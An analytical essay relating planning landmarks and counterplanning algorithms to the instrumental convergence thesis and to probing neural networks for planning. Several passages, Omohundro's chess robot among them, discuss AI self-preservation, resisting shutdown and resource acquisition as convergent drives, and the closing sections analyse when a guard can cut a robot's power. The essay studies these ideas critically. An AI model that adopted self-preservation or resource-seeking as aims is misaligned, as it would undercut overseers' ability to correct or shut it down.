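# Planning landmarks, instrumental convergence and the detection of planning in AI models

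## What a landmark is and what the convergence thesis claims

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program receives a description of a situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every such sequence. If a walled town has only one gate, being at the gate is a landmark for leaving by car, whichever streets the driver takes.

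The instrumental convergence thesis comes from a separate literature, on the risks of advanced AI. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental ones, such as staying in operation or gathering resources. These shared goals resemble landmarks, which are intermediate steps that a single goal requires. Landmarks might also help researchers detect planning. If a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training) carried information about the landmarks still ahead of it, that might be evidence that it plans. Both the comparison and this method of detection depend on the details of the definitions.

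### Planning tasks and landmarks

The standard definition of a landmark comes from Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*. They use STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971 in which a state of the world is simply the set of facts true in it. An action *a* consists of three sets of facts. Its preconditions, pre(*a*), must all hold before the action is possible. Its add list, add(*a*), contains the facts it makes true, and its delete list, del(*a*), the facts it makes false. If the preconditions hold in state *s*, then

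Result(*s*, *a*) = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) − del(*a*)

and otherwise the result is undefined. A planning task is a triple (*A*, *I*, *G*) of a set of actions, an initial state and a set of goal facts. A plan is a sequence of actions from *A* that starts in *I* and ends in a state containing all of *G*. Other facts may hold there as well.

A fact *L* is a landmark for the task if, for every plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, including long and wasteful ones, there is some *i* from 0 to *n* such that *L* is true after the first *i* actions.

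The running example in *Ordered Landmarks* comes from Blocksworld, a toy world in which a robot arm moves one block at a time. Blocks A, B and C stand on the table and D sits on C. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. The arm can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, which planners write as clear(C) for block C. At the start clear(C) is false. It is not part of the goal, but it is a landmark because every plan has to make it true: C must move, and D is on top of it. The arm must also hold C at some point, and hold B, so those facts are landmarks too. The shortest plan has six actions: lift D off C, put it on the table, pick up C, stack it on A, pick up B, stack it on D. "D is on the table" occurs in this plan but is not a landmark, because the arm could instead put D on B, move C onto A, then put D on C and B on D.

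Landmarks are relative to one initial state and one goal. Without "C on A" in the goal, two actions are enough: pick up B and stack it on D. C stays covered throughout this plan, so clear(C) is no longer a landmark.

Some landmarks are trivial. Any fact in the initial state satisfies the definition at *i* = 0, and any goal fact satisfies it at *i* = *n*, so these landmarks add no information about the route between start and goal. In the degenerate case where a task has no plan, every fact is a landmark because there is no plan to serve as a counterexample.

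Hoffmann and colleagues give an example of a small road map in which the only landmarks are trivial. A traveller wants to get from A to D and can go either through B and C or through E. The second route is shorter, but neither is compulsory, so being at E is not a landmark. However, the traveller must at some point be at C or at E. This is a disjunctive landmark, a set of facts of which at least one must become true in every plan. Another example is "D is on the table, on A or on B" in the Blocksworld task, because the arm has to put D down somewhere other than on C before it can pick up C. In their conference tutorial *Landmarks*, Karpas and Richter (2010) give the example of a parcel that must travel in one of two aircraft. They add that the number of possible disjunctions is large and that a planner has to restrict it. It is always possible to write a disjunction wide enough to cover every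 option, but it carries no information.

A few alternative ways of reaching a goal can be enough to eliminate its landmarks. One test domain involved interplanetary rovers that collect samples and images. With several rovers, Hoffmann and colleagues detected no non-trivial landmarks, because another rover could nearly always do the job, so they used only one. Landmarks may be similarly hard to find in open-ended settings.

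Landmarks can also be ordered. A necessary order holds between *L* and *L′* if, whenever a sequence of actions makes *L′* true, *L* was true in the state immediately before. For example, a block must be clear immediately before the arm picks it up, and the arm must be holding C immediately before it puts C on A. Such an order usually holds because every action that could make *L′* true has *L* as a precondition. Hoffmann and colleagues also define a weaker version, the greedy necessary order, which covers only the first time *L′* becomes true. D must be clear immediately before C becomes clear for the first time, since the arm has to lift D off C. Later, C might become clear again because the arm has lifted A off it, in which case D need not have been clear.

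### How hard landmarks are to recognise, and what planners do with them

Deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. This means a computer can do it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the task, but the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved within such a limit. No known method solves every case in a feasible time.

Hoffmann and colleagues prove that testing whether a fact is a landmark is as hard as testing whether a planning task is solvable. In one direction, they consider a fact *L* that is in neither the initial state nor the goal, and remove every action that adds *L*. *L* is a landmark exactly when no plan is left, because every plan must then have depended on *L*. In the other direction, they take any planning task and add a bypass. The new initial state contains only a new fact, *F*. One action exchanges *F* for the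 old initial state, another exchanges *F* for a new fact *L*, and a third produces the entire goal from *L*. The enlarged task always has a plan that uses the bypass, and *L* is a landmark exactly when the original task has no plan.

Practical planners use faster tests that miss some landmarks. A task can also have landmarks that no agent acting in it has recognised, because being a landmark is a property of the task and doesn't depend on whether anything represents it as one.

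Planners have used landmarks mainly in two ways. One is to split a task into pieces, as Hoffmann and colleagues do. Their program gives an ordinary planner the nearest unachieved landmarks as short-range goals and repeats this each time the planner reaches one of them. On delivery problems with 40 packages, a planner called FF (version 1.0) solved 15% of the instances on its own and all of them with landmarks. On the instances that both versions solved, plans were longer with landmarks, averaging 429 actions against 351 without them.

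The other use of landmarks is to estimate how far a state is from the goal. A state with fewer landmarks left to achieve is probably nearer the goal, so the search can favour it. LAMA, described in detail in *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014), worked this way and won its track of the 2008 International Planning Competition. Richter and Westphal report that landmarks brought only a moderate gain when all actions cost the same, but a substantial one when costs differed. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) still applies this counting, using landmarks generalised from earlier plans. *From domain-landmark graph learning to problem-landmark graph generation* (2025) presents a method that learns probable landmark orders from example tasks, though some of these orders may be false.

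Karpas and Richter also show how the first use can go wrong. In a puzzle called the Sussman anomaly, C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that takes the landmarks as successive targets puts B on C straight away, since that is part of the goal. It then has to take B off to get at A. Later it stacks A on B while B is still on the table, and has to undo that too. The resulting plan has 14 actions, when six would be enough. The targets were all real landmarks, but the planner added unnecessary actions by achieving each one as soon as possible, without regard to the rest of the plan.

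### The convergence thesis

Steve Omohundro gave the thesis its first developed form. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in the proceedings of a 2008 conference, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving themselves, making their goals explicit and protecting them from change, protecting themselves, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by the robot's own measure, and it will act to prevent that even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

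Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied the wording that most later authors quote. Certain instrumental values are convergent in that attaining them would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised, for a wide range of final goals and of situations, and Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. There are five:

- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists later can still work towards its goal;
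- goal-content integrity, since an agent whose final goals have changed will no longer work towards the present ones;
- cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning makes for better decisions;
- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
- resource acquisition, since matter, energy, space and time are of use for almost any project.

Bostrom attaches exceptions to nearly all of these. An agent may change its own goals to be a credible partner in a deal. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need of more intelligence. An agent without the technology to exploit new resources easily may not find them worth the effort. Even where the convergent reasons apply, Bostrom holds that they let us predict only what an agent will pursue, not the particular actions it will take.

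The word "implying" in Bostrom's statement links two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization is the claim that several values would increase the chances of an agent's final goal being realised, across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values. Agents may not pursue something that would help with a goal, because they usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad says that money from robbing a bank would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob one even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad then argues that the case for AI as an existential threat needs a far stronger premise than Goal Pursuit, namely that agents would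 pursue such values to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

The distinction is sound, but the example is limited because it relies on people having many values that restrain one another. Bostrom worries about an agent that wants only, say, more digits of pi, and such an agent has no scruples to weigh against the money. The size of the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit depends on what artificial agents turn out to value, which we cannot work out from the logic of means and ends.

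### Helpful, best and unavoidable steps

"Would help with many goals" can be read in several ways, and a landmark corresponds to only one of them. On the weakest reading, an action helps if it is more useful than doing nothing. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a wiki page last edited in February 2025, argues that this standard is too low. Paying one seller $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco is more useful than doing nothing, because it would get a traveller there, but someone else sells a ticket for $400. The page instead calls a type of strategy convergent if, for the great majority of possible goals (it suggests at least 90%), the best available policy is of that type.

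The condition for a landmark is stricter still, because a landmark must occur in every plan, good or bad. Karpas and Richter mention an intermediate notion, the "optimal landmark", which is true at some point in every optimal plan. All landmarks are optimal landmarks, but the reverse is not true. On the road map above, being at E is an optimal landmark, because the shortest route passes through it, but it is not a landmark. GreaterWrong's version of convergence is close to the claim that most goals share an optimal landmark. Bostrom's wording requires only that the step make the goal more likely to be achieved.

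If a step really is a landmark, Thorstad's gap narrows. An agent that reaches the goal must have passed through the step, whatever else it values, though it can still abandon the goal. Robbing a bank is not a landmark for anything most people want money for, since they can earn the money instead. That is part of why they give up so little by having scruples about robbery.

However, Bostrom's list does not translate neatly into landmarks. For self-preservation, if a robot is running at the start, "the robot is running" is part of the initial state and therefore a trivial landmark for every goal. Even a plan whose last action switches the robot off satisfies the definition. Bostrom means that the fact should *stay* true, and necessary orders come closer to capturing this. If running is a precondition of every action, the robot must be running immediately before any new fact becomes true. Resources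 are also hard to translate, because more of them is usually better, whereas a fact either is a landmark or is not. At most, some particular minimum ("has enough fuel to reach the depot") could be one.

### Necessary steps, drives and what a network represents

Every successful agent may take a particular action without wanting to take it for its own sake. GreaterWrong's page illustrates this with aeroplane tickets. Suppose nobody can board an aeroplane without buying a ticket. It would be absurd to conclude that everyone on board enjoys buying tickets and would probably buy another if offered one. The passengers wanted to be somewhere and expected that buying this ticket would get them there. They have no separate motive to buy tickets, let alone one that operates whether or not they have a journey to make.

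In planning terms, the ticket is a landmark for being on board, and an agent can pass through a landmark without valuing it. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" for a similar reason. It suggests an inner urge that people feel and sometimes resist, and nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, though doing so prevents trouble that would interfere with many other aims. A useful means can also become a separate motive, as in GreaterWrong's example of human curiosity, where evolution made people want knowledge for its own sake. But that is a result of how humans evolved, and the usefulness of knowledge alone doesn't imply it.

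Every sequence of actions that reaches a goal passes through all of that goal's landmarks, even if the actions were chosen at random. If a system makes clear(C) true on its way to the finished stack, that is therefore no evidence that it foresaw the need to do so, and evidence of such foresight has to come from inside the system.

Researchers have two basic tools for looking there, probes and interventions. As a neural network runs, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a particular property from those numbers. For a network that plays with blocks, a researcher could record the activations at many moments, label each moment by whether the arm will clear C within the next few moves, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. If the probe also predicts well on games it has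 not seen, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. An intervention tests whether it does. The researcher changes the activations, for instance so that the probe's prediction flips from "will clear C" to "will not", and checks whether the network's moves change to match.

Do landmarks make the convergence thesis precise enough to work out which steps a given set of goals shares, or do they capture only the rare steps that no agent can avoid? If a probe finds landmarks inside a network, and intervening on them changes what the network does, does that show that the network plans?

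## Shared landmarks of a robot with four possible goals

A landmark is defined for one goal, while the convergence thesis is about many goals. One way to connect them is to list each goal's landmarks and see which facts appear on every list. The robot task below is a constructed example, small enough to check by hand.

### The task

A robot is switched on and standing in a hall. A locked door separates the hall from a corridor, which leads to a lab, a store and a roof. The key hangs on a hook in the hall. The robot will receive one of four goals: analyse a sample in the lab, move a box in the store, align an aerial on the roof, or light the lamp in the hall. Besides the preconditions in the table, every action has the precondition "on".

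| Action | Other preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | in the hall, key on the hook | holding the key | key on the hook |
| Unlock the door (the key stays in the lock) | in the hall, holding the key | door unlocked | holding the key |
| Move between hall and corridor | in the place it leaves, door unlocked | in the place it enters | in the place it leaves |
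| Move between corridor and lab, store or roof | in the place it leaves | in the place it enters | in the place it leaves |
| Analyse the sample | in the lab | sample analysed | nothing |
| Move the box | in the store | box moved | nothing |
| Align the aerial | on the roof | aerial aligned | nothing |
| Light the lamp | in the hall | lamp lit | nothing |
| Switch off | none | nothing | on |

Three facts are true at the start: "on", "in the hall" and "key on the hook". No action adds "on", so a robot that switches itself off stays off. The shortest plan for the lamp has one action, and the shortest plan for the sample has five: take the key, unlock the door, go to the corridor, go to the lab, analyse.

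### Testing a candidate

The exact test removes every action that adds the fact and checks whether a plan remains, which is as hard as planning itself. Hoffmann and colleagues make the test faster by also ignoring everything that actions make false, so a fact stays true once it has been added. A program starts from the initial facts, adds whatever the available actions can make true, and repeats this until the goal is reached or a round adds nothing new.

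To test whether "holding the key" is a landmark for the goal "sample analysed", the program removes the only action that adds it, taking the key. In the first round the robot can light the lamp, which adds "lamp lit", or switch itself off, which adds nothing and, because deletions are ignored, removes nothing. The second round adds nothing new, because unlocking the door requires the key and entering the corridor requires an unlocked door. The process stops before reaching the goal, so holding the key is a landmark.

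To test "in the store" as a candidate landmark for the same goal, the program removes only the move from the corridor to the store. Round one adds "holding the key" and "lamp lit", round two "door unlocked", round three "in the corridor", round four "in the lab" and "on the roof", and round five "sample analysed". The simplified robot is then in four places at once, including the hall, because moving does not make its earlier location false. The goal is still reachable, so the test does not prove that the store is a landmark. The store is in fact not a landmark, because the five-action plan never goes there.

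Any fact the test identifies as a landmark is always one. Suppose some real plan never made the candidate true. That plan would contain none of the removed actions. It would also still work if actions deleted nothing, because preconditions only require facts to be true, so extra true facts cannot block an action. The plan would therefore solve the simplified task. So if the simplified task has no solution, every real plan must make the candidate true at some point. Helmert and Röger (2025) use the same reasoning in *Planning and Optimization*, a university lecture course, to prove in general that every fact that is a landmark when nothing is ever deleted is also a landmark of the original task.

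The reverse is false, because ignoring deletions makes tasks easier. Suppose the robot starts with a charged battery, but climbing to the roof leaves it with too little charge to align the aerial. It still has enough to plug in to the only socket, which is on the roof. Every real plan for aligning the aerial then includes plugging in. In the simplified task the battery never runs down, so the robot can align the aerial straight away, and the test fails to identify "plugged in" as a landmark. The standard test therefore misses landmarks that exist only because something gets used up, and these matter to a thesis about resources.

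*Sound and Complete Landmarks for And/Or Graphs* (Keyder, Richter and Helmert, 2010) recovers some of these landmarks by treating small sets of facts as single facts. When the sets are pairs, "on the roof and charged" counts as one fact. Because climbing uses up the charge, the robot can only make this fact true by charging on the roof, so the method identifies plugging in as a landmark.

Causal landmarks are facts that are part of the goal or that every plan uses as a precondition of some action. On 29 tasks from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the method from the LAMA planner found 605 of them. A complete search of the deletion-free tasks found 2.7 times as many on average, and the version that used pairs of facts found 5.3 times as many. On parcel-delivery tasks, neither found more than LAMA's method. Large enough sets of facts would reveal every causal landmark, but the encoding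 grows exponentially with set size, and even with pairs the program ran out of time or memory on several tasks.

### Working backwards from the goal

Hoffmann and colleagues find candidates for the test by backchaining, the other main method for finding landmarks, which starts from the goal. If all the actions that can make a landmark true share a precondition, that precondition is also a landmark. Only one action makes "sample analysed" true, and it requires the robot to be in the lab. The only move into the lab starts in the corridor. The robot can enter the corridor from the hall, the lab, the store or the roof. These four moves share no precondition except "on", so the chain stops before it reaches the key.

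Richter and Westphal avoid this in LAMA by considering only the actions that could make a fact true for the first time. If the program removes all moves into the corridor, even the simplified robot never gets to the lab, the store or the roof, so it must first enter the corridor from the hall. That move requires an unlocked door, and unlocking the door requires the key. Hoffmann and colleagues instead consider the actions that become possible earliest, which is a riskier shortcut. On their road map from A to D, this shortcut produces the candidate "at E", which the removal test then has to reject because E lies only on the shorter route.

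A third procedure, which Keyder and colleagues credit to Zhu and Givan, finds all the causal landmarks of the deletion-free task together. It assigns a set LM of facts to every action *a* and every fact *f*:

LM(*a*) = the union of LM(*p*) over all preconditions *p* of *a*

LM(*f*) = {*f*} ∪ the intersection of LM(*a*) over all actions *a* that add *f*

For a fact that is true at the start, LM(*f*) contains only *f*. The rule for actions uses a union because an action needs all of its preconditions, while the rule for facts uses an intersection because any one action that adds the fact is enough. In the version that Helmert and Röger teach, every set starts full, and the program applies the two rules until the sets stop shrinking. "Holding the key" stays in the set for "in the corridor" because the robot needs the key to enter the corridor from the hall, and it can enter from the other three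 places only after it has already entered from the hall.

### Intersecting the four goals

If a fact can be made true in several ways, its landmarks are thus only those that all of these ways share. The same applies to alternative goals. The table shows which non-trivial facts are landmarks for each goal.

| Fact | Sample | Box | Aerial | Lamp | Share of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the key | yes | yes | yes | no | 3/4 |
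| Door unlocked | yes | yes | yes | no | 3/4 |
| In the corridor | yes | yes | yes | no | 3/4 |
| In the lab | yes | no | no | no | 1/4 |
| In the store | no | yes | no | no | 1/4 |
| On the roof | no | no | yes | no | 1/4 |

The three initial facts are trivial landmarks for all four goals. This includes "on", even though the robot has to keep it true until its last action. No non-trivial fact is a landmark for all four goals.

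A shared landmark for a set of goals is a landmark for the single goal of achieving at least one of them. A planner could therefore find shared landmarks with the ordinary algorithms, by adding a new fact "finished" and four actions that produce it, one for each goal. Shared landmarks are scarce because each extra goal adds another way to finish. One easy goal, such as lighting a lamp within reach, can eliminate every non-trivial landmark that the others share.

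The last column of the table is a more forgiving measure. For a list of *n* goals,

share(*L*) = (number of goals for which *L* is a landmark) / *n*

Holding the key has a share of 75%. This captures something of the convergence thesis, since three unrelated jobs require the same first step. But the figure depends heavily on how the goals are listed, even if the key, the door and the corridor stay the same. Adding six more jobs in the hall lowers the share to 3/10. Splitting the sample analysis into ten separate goals instead raises it to 12/13.

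The same four jobs give a different share if the robot may receive any combination of them, from a single job to all four. Of the 15 combinations, only the lamp on its own is possible without the key, so the key is necessary for 14/15, or 93%. GreaterWrong's page on instrumental convergence suggested a threshold of 90% of goals, though for the best strategy rather than a necessary step. The key falls below that threshold when the robot has one job and passes it when the robot may have several, because a goal with several parts has all the landmarks of each part. Other things being equal, agents that want many things will share more landmarks than agents that want only one.

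If each goal were weighted by its probability, the key's share would no longer depend on how finely someone has divided the list of goals. It would be the probability that the robot's goal lies beyond the door. That probability has to come from knowledge of which goals such robots tend to have, because the planning task does not supply it.

Impossible goals also distort the measure, because every fact is a landmark for them. If the list includes a fifth goal, fetching a file from a cellar the robot can't enter, the share for the key rises from 3/4 to 4/5 and the share for being on the roof rises from 1/4 to 2/5. If the robot is switched off at the start, all the original goals are impossible and every fact has a share of 100%. Anyone who uses the measure must first remove the goals that have no plan, and identifying them is as hard as finding landmarks.

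### Alternatives and useful extras

Suppose the original task also included a ladder in the hall and an open window high in the wall to the corridor. The robot could pick up the ladder and climb through the window. Each of the three far goals would then have a plan that uses neither the key nor the unlocked door, so the shares of both would drop from 3/4 to zero, while the corridor's share would stay at 3/4.

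Holding the key is no longer a landmark by itself, but it is part of a disjunctive landmark. In every plan for a far goal, the robot at some point holds the key or the ladder. Another disjunctive landmark is "the door is unlocked or the robot holds the ladder". LAMA would ignore this second one because Richter and Westphal restrict it to disjunctions of at most four facts, all of the same kind.

Bostrom's "resources" are closer to such a disjunction than to the key. They are useful because they provide some way past an obstacle, and different agents can use different resources. The claim that agents will converge on resources in this broad sense may still hold once the ladder is available, but the claim that they will converge on keys does not.

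Some means are useful without being part of an interesting disjunction. Suppose the robot must bring six boxes from the store to the hall and can carry only one at a time. Opening the door takes two actions, and each box then takes six (two moves to the store, one to pick it up, two moves back and one to put it down), so the whole plan has 38 actions. If the hall contains a trolley that holds all six boxes, the robot can open the door (two actions), take the trolley (one), go to the store (two), load (six), return (two) and unload (six), which makes 19. The trolley halves the number of actions. It is an optimal landmark, since every shortest plan uses it, but it is not a landmark, because carrying the boxes one by one also succeeds. With a single box, the trolley is not an optimal landmark either, because fetching it lengthens the plan from eight actions to nine.

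In *Relevance Score*, Kim and Sridharan (2024) designed a method for such facts, which appear in many plans but not all. The method scores each fact by how often it occurs in plans for the goal. The score guided a planner's search better than LAMA's landmarks did on problems that lack non-trivial landmarks, but worse on problems where landmarks are well defined.

Resources can be landmarks only as minimum amounts. In *Landmarks for Numeric Planning Problems*, Scala, Haslum and colleagues extend the definition to tasks with numbers, where a landmark is a region of values that every solution has to pass through. Suppose the robot's battery starts with 2 units, and the robot can add more only in the hall, one unit at a time. The lamp needs 1 unit, the sample 4, the box 6 and the aerial 9. "At least 6 units" is a landmark for the box and the aerial, but not for the sample. The highest threshold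 that the three far goals share is 4, the lowest of their requirements. For all four goals it is 1, which the robot already has.

The shared landmark is therefore always the amount that the least demanding goal requires. "At least 10 units" is not a landmark for any of the goals. A tenth unit might still help if the aerial were stuck or the robot took a wrong turn, and much of the case for acquiring resources is that they can be useful in this way even when no goal requires them.

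### The choice of description

The ladder and the trolley changed what the robot could do, but a landmark can also disappear when only the description of the robot's actions changes. In the original task, taking the key and unlocking the door are two actions. Someone else might describe them as one action, "open the door with the key", which requires the key on the hook and makes "door unlocked" true. The robot's movements are the same, but the definition of a landmark applies only to the states before and after each action, and the robot now takes the key and leaves it in the lock within a single action. "Holding the key" is true in none of those states, so it is no longer a landmark for any goal. Dividing actions more finely can add landmarks. If reaching for the hook were a separate action, "hand at the hook" would become a landmark for three of the four goals.

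The landmarks also depend on which facts the planning problem includes. According to the table of actions, the key stays in the lock, but no fact records this. Such a fact would be a landmark for all three far goals, because every plan for them makes it true, even though no action requires it. Helmert and Röger call landmarks of this kind incidental and treat causal landmarks as the desirable ones. The convergence thesis needs the same restriction, because an incidental landmark is not a means to anything. For example, if every robot that opens the door also scratches the lock, the scratch is an incidental landmark.

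Landmarks also depend on the names of objects. If a second, identical key hangs beside the first, neither "holding key 1" nor "holding key 2" is a landmark, although the robot still needs a key. In *Revisiting Landmarks*, Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt point out that ordinary landmarks refer to particular objects in a particular problem, and so contain no general knowledge about a domain. Their generalized landmarks instead use functions of the state that treat all similar objects alike. One such function would count the keys in the robot's hand, and "holding at least one key" would then be a landmark.

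This matters for the convergence thesis because its typical instrumental goals, such as money or computing power, are general in the same way. An agent that needs money does not need any particular banknote. The organisers of a planning competition fix the facts and actions in advance, which settles which landmarks exist. Nobody has fixed them for an agent acting in the open world, so which landmarks exist can depend on the level of detail the analyst chooses.

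### When actions can fail

So far, every action has had only one possible outcome. Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025), in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, extend landmarks to tasks in which an action has several possible outcomes, each with a known probability. A solution to such a task is a policy, a rule that chooses an action for each state. The same policy can produce different histories, or sequences of states, by chance. They define a landmark as a condition that is true at some point in every history that reaches the goal, under any policy.

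To find such landmarks, they turn each possible outcome of an action into a separate action with a guaranteed result, as though the planner could choose which outcome occurs. They prove that any landmark of this simplified task is also a landmark of the original one, so the existing algorithms still work.

This definition considers only successful histories. If the key snaps in the lock half the time, holding it is still a landmark, because every successful history for a far goal includes it. But if the door has a one-in-a-million chance of springing open when the robot pushes it, some successful history doesn't include holding the key, so holding the key is no longer a landmark. When keys snap half the time, a spare raises the chance of getting through from 50% to 75%, but holding the spare isn't a landmark, because the first key may work. Bostrom's thesis is about steps like this, which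 make success more likely, and adding probabilities to the task does not turn them into landmarks.

Chan and colleagues then used landmarks to guide planning. If each state offers *b* choices and the goal is *d* steps away, an exhaustive search takes time on the order of *b*^*d*. In the best case, *k* evenly spaced landmarks, the last being the goal, reduce this to *k* × *b*^(*d*/*k*). For example, with ten choices per state and a goal six steps away, three landmarks reduce the figure from a million to 300.

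Their program, LAMP, builds on UCT, a standard method that simulates many possible continuations before each action and estimates from them how good each choice is. LAMP makes two estimates for every action: its value for reaching the next landmark, *Q*_landmark, and its value for reaching the final goal, *Q*_goal. It then picks the action with the highest

α × *Q*_landmark + (1 − α) × *Q*_goal

where α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the program is identical to UCT, and at α = 1 it considers only the next landmark.

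LAMP did significantly better than UCT on 25 of 29 problems in which the goal always remained reachable. The benefit was largest when there was little time to simulate. In a version of Blocksworld where blocks sometimes slip from the gripper, with 50 simulations per decision, UCT needed 149 actions on average and LAMP needed 63 at α = 0.2. With 5,000 simulations, UCT needed 20 and LAMP needed 16. LAMP did significantly better on only 11 of another 29 problems, which came from domains where a wrong move could make the goal unreachable.

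One of the latter shows how a true landmark can mislead a planner. A car has to cross a triangular network of one-way roads. Each move carries a 50% risk of a flat tyre, only some places have a spare, and only one route is safe. With 1,000 simulations per decision, UCT reached the goal in every run, while LAMP reached it in 41% of runs at α = 0.2 and 12% at α = 1. The quickest way to achieve the first landmark led the car onto an unsafe road. Choosing the quickest way only lengthened the plan in the Sussman anomaly, but here it could make the goal unreachable.

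## Blocking an opponent whose goal is unknown

A defender who doesn't know which of several goals an opponent is pursuing can look for a landmark that the goals share, a fact that all of them require, and make it false. Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2022) built an algorithm on this idea in *Anticipatory Counterplanning*. They also had to deal with the problem that arose with self-preservation, which is that the basic definition of a landmark doesn't cover keeping a fact true.

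### The police task

In the main example, a terrorist has carried out an attack and wants to leave the city by bus, train or plane. The police know these three options but not which one the terrorist has chosen. The terrorist must first call a partner from a phone booth that the police have not tapped, and then get to the right station. The police can drive a patrol car around a grid of cells, set up a checkpoint in a cell, and tap booths from the police station. Cameras show them what the terrorist does. At each time step, both sides take one action simultaneously.

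The police could treat the three escapes as one goal, leaving the city by any route, but no police plan can block all three. They could also wait for the terrorist's movements to reveal the destination. Each time they rule out an escape, a landmark has to be common to fewer goals, so the remaining goals share at least as many landmarks as before. But the terrorist gets closer to the station while the police wait, which leaves them less time to act on what they have learned.

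Pozanco and colleagues count a counterplan as valid only if it leaves the opponent unable to achieve any of the goals that the defender still considers possible. The defender can confirm this only afterwards, because it depends on what the opponent was going to do.

### Counterplanning landmarks

A fact *L* is a counterplanning landmark if it meets three conditions:

1. *L* is a landmark for every goal that the opponent may still be pursuing. This makes it a shared landmark, for a list of goals that shrinks as the defender observes more.
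2. The defender has an action that makes *L* false. The police cannot pick the terrorist up and put them somewhere else, but they can stop a cell from being free by setting up a control there.
3. The defender can make *L* false before the opponent stops needing it.

To check the timing, the algorithm computes all the optimal plans for all the remaining goals. In each plan it finds the last action that has *L* as a precondition. If last(*L*, π) is the position of that action in plan π, the condition is

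cost of making *L* false < the smallest last(*L*, π) over all these plans

The smallest value covers the worst case for the defender, in which the opponent finishes with *L* as early as possible. The paper's formula also allows a tie, though its text specifies fewer actions. Pozanco and colleagues also assume that the opponent cannot make *L* true again.

### Facts that have to stay true

The group's earlier paper, *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (2018), used a different timing test, which required the defender to be able to make the landmark false by the time the opponent could make it true. This is reasonable for a fact the opponent still has to achieve, such as "holding the key", but the opponent needs no time to achieve a fact that is true at the start, so the defender is always too late. Under this test, switching a robot off would never count as a way to stop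 it, because the robot is already on at the start.

The 2022 version is based on when the opponent stops needing the fact. In the task where the robot has four possible goals, this last-step rule separates the three trivial landmarks that every goal shares. For each fact, the table shows the last action in the shortest plan that requires it.

| Fact true at the start | Sample, box or aerial | Lamp |
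|---|---|---|
| On | action 5 of 5 | action 1 of 1 |
| In the hall | action 3 of 5 | action 1 of 1 |
| Key on the hook | action 1 of 5 | never |

For the three far goals, the robot can leave the hall with its third action, and the key has to be on the hook only for its first action. But the robot must stay on until its final action, whichever goal it has. This makes Omohundro's point about the chess robot precise, and it distinguishes "on" from facts that merely happen to be true at the start.

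It also means that the robot no longer needs to be on once it has lit the lamp. A robot whose goal was to keep the lamp lit for as long as possible, and which had to keep tending it, would need to stay on indefinitely. The strength of the case for self-preservation therefore depends on whether an agent can finish its goal.

The repaired definition still has a gap, because a fact that is true at the start automatically meets the first condition. On the road map from A to D, "the road through E is open" is true at the start, the optimal plan requires it, and the police may be able to close the road in time. All three conditions hold, yet the traveller can still reach D by the longer route. Counting only causal landmarks excludes this case, because the longer route does not require the road through E to be open. "On" still counts as a causal landmark because every action requires it.

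The LAMA planner has a related rule for landmarks that a plan must achieve again. LAMA normally stops counting a landmark as outstanding once the landmark is marked as achieved. Richter and Westphal make an exception if the landmark has since become false and either is part of the goal or must be true immediately before another landmark that the plan has not yet achieved.

Suppose the robot reaches the lab and then switches itself off before analysing the sample. "On" must be true immediately before "sample analysed", so LAMA would list "on" as required again, and its count of outstanding landmarks would rise from one to two. If the robot had switched itself off after the analysis, the count would have stayed at zero.

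LAMA's rule and the last-step rule thus agree about when the robot can do without power. But LAMA's rule applies only after the fact has become false, whereas the last-step rule gives a deadline in advance. LAMA's count also understates the loss, because it treats "on" as one more thing to achieve even though no action in the task can switch the robot back on.

*Landmark Progression in Heuristic Search* (Büchner, Keller and colleagues, 2023) proves that both of LAMA's reasons for requiring a landmark again are correct. It also identifies an error in how LAMA handles "reasonable" orders. Such an order puts A before B because a planner that achieved B first would have to undo it and achieve it again. LAMA does not count B as achieved until it has counted A, even if B was true from the start. In the paper's counterexample, LAMA therefore still marks a landmark as outstanding after the goal has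 been reached. Correcting the error hardly changed how many of 2,772 benchmark tasks LAMA solved, but the corrected version found the lower-cost plan in about 204 tasks and the original in about 161.

### Acting before the goal is known

Acting before any shared landmark is available can also be worthwhile, because waiting may leave too little time. Suppose a guard needs four actions to cut the robot's power, three to walk to the switch and one to pull it, and the power goes off at the end of the fourth. At first the guard cannot be sure of stopping the robot, which might light the lamp immediately. Then the robot takes the key. A robot following the shortest plan for the lamp would not do this, so only the three far goals remain, and each requires power for four more actions. If the guard has stood still until now, the power will go off only at the end of the robot's fourth action, which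 is too late. A guard who started walking when the robot started moving needs only three more actions, and can stop the robot without knowing which of the three goals it has.

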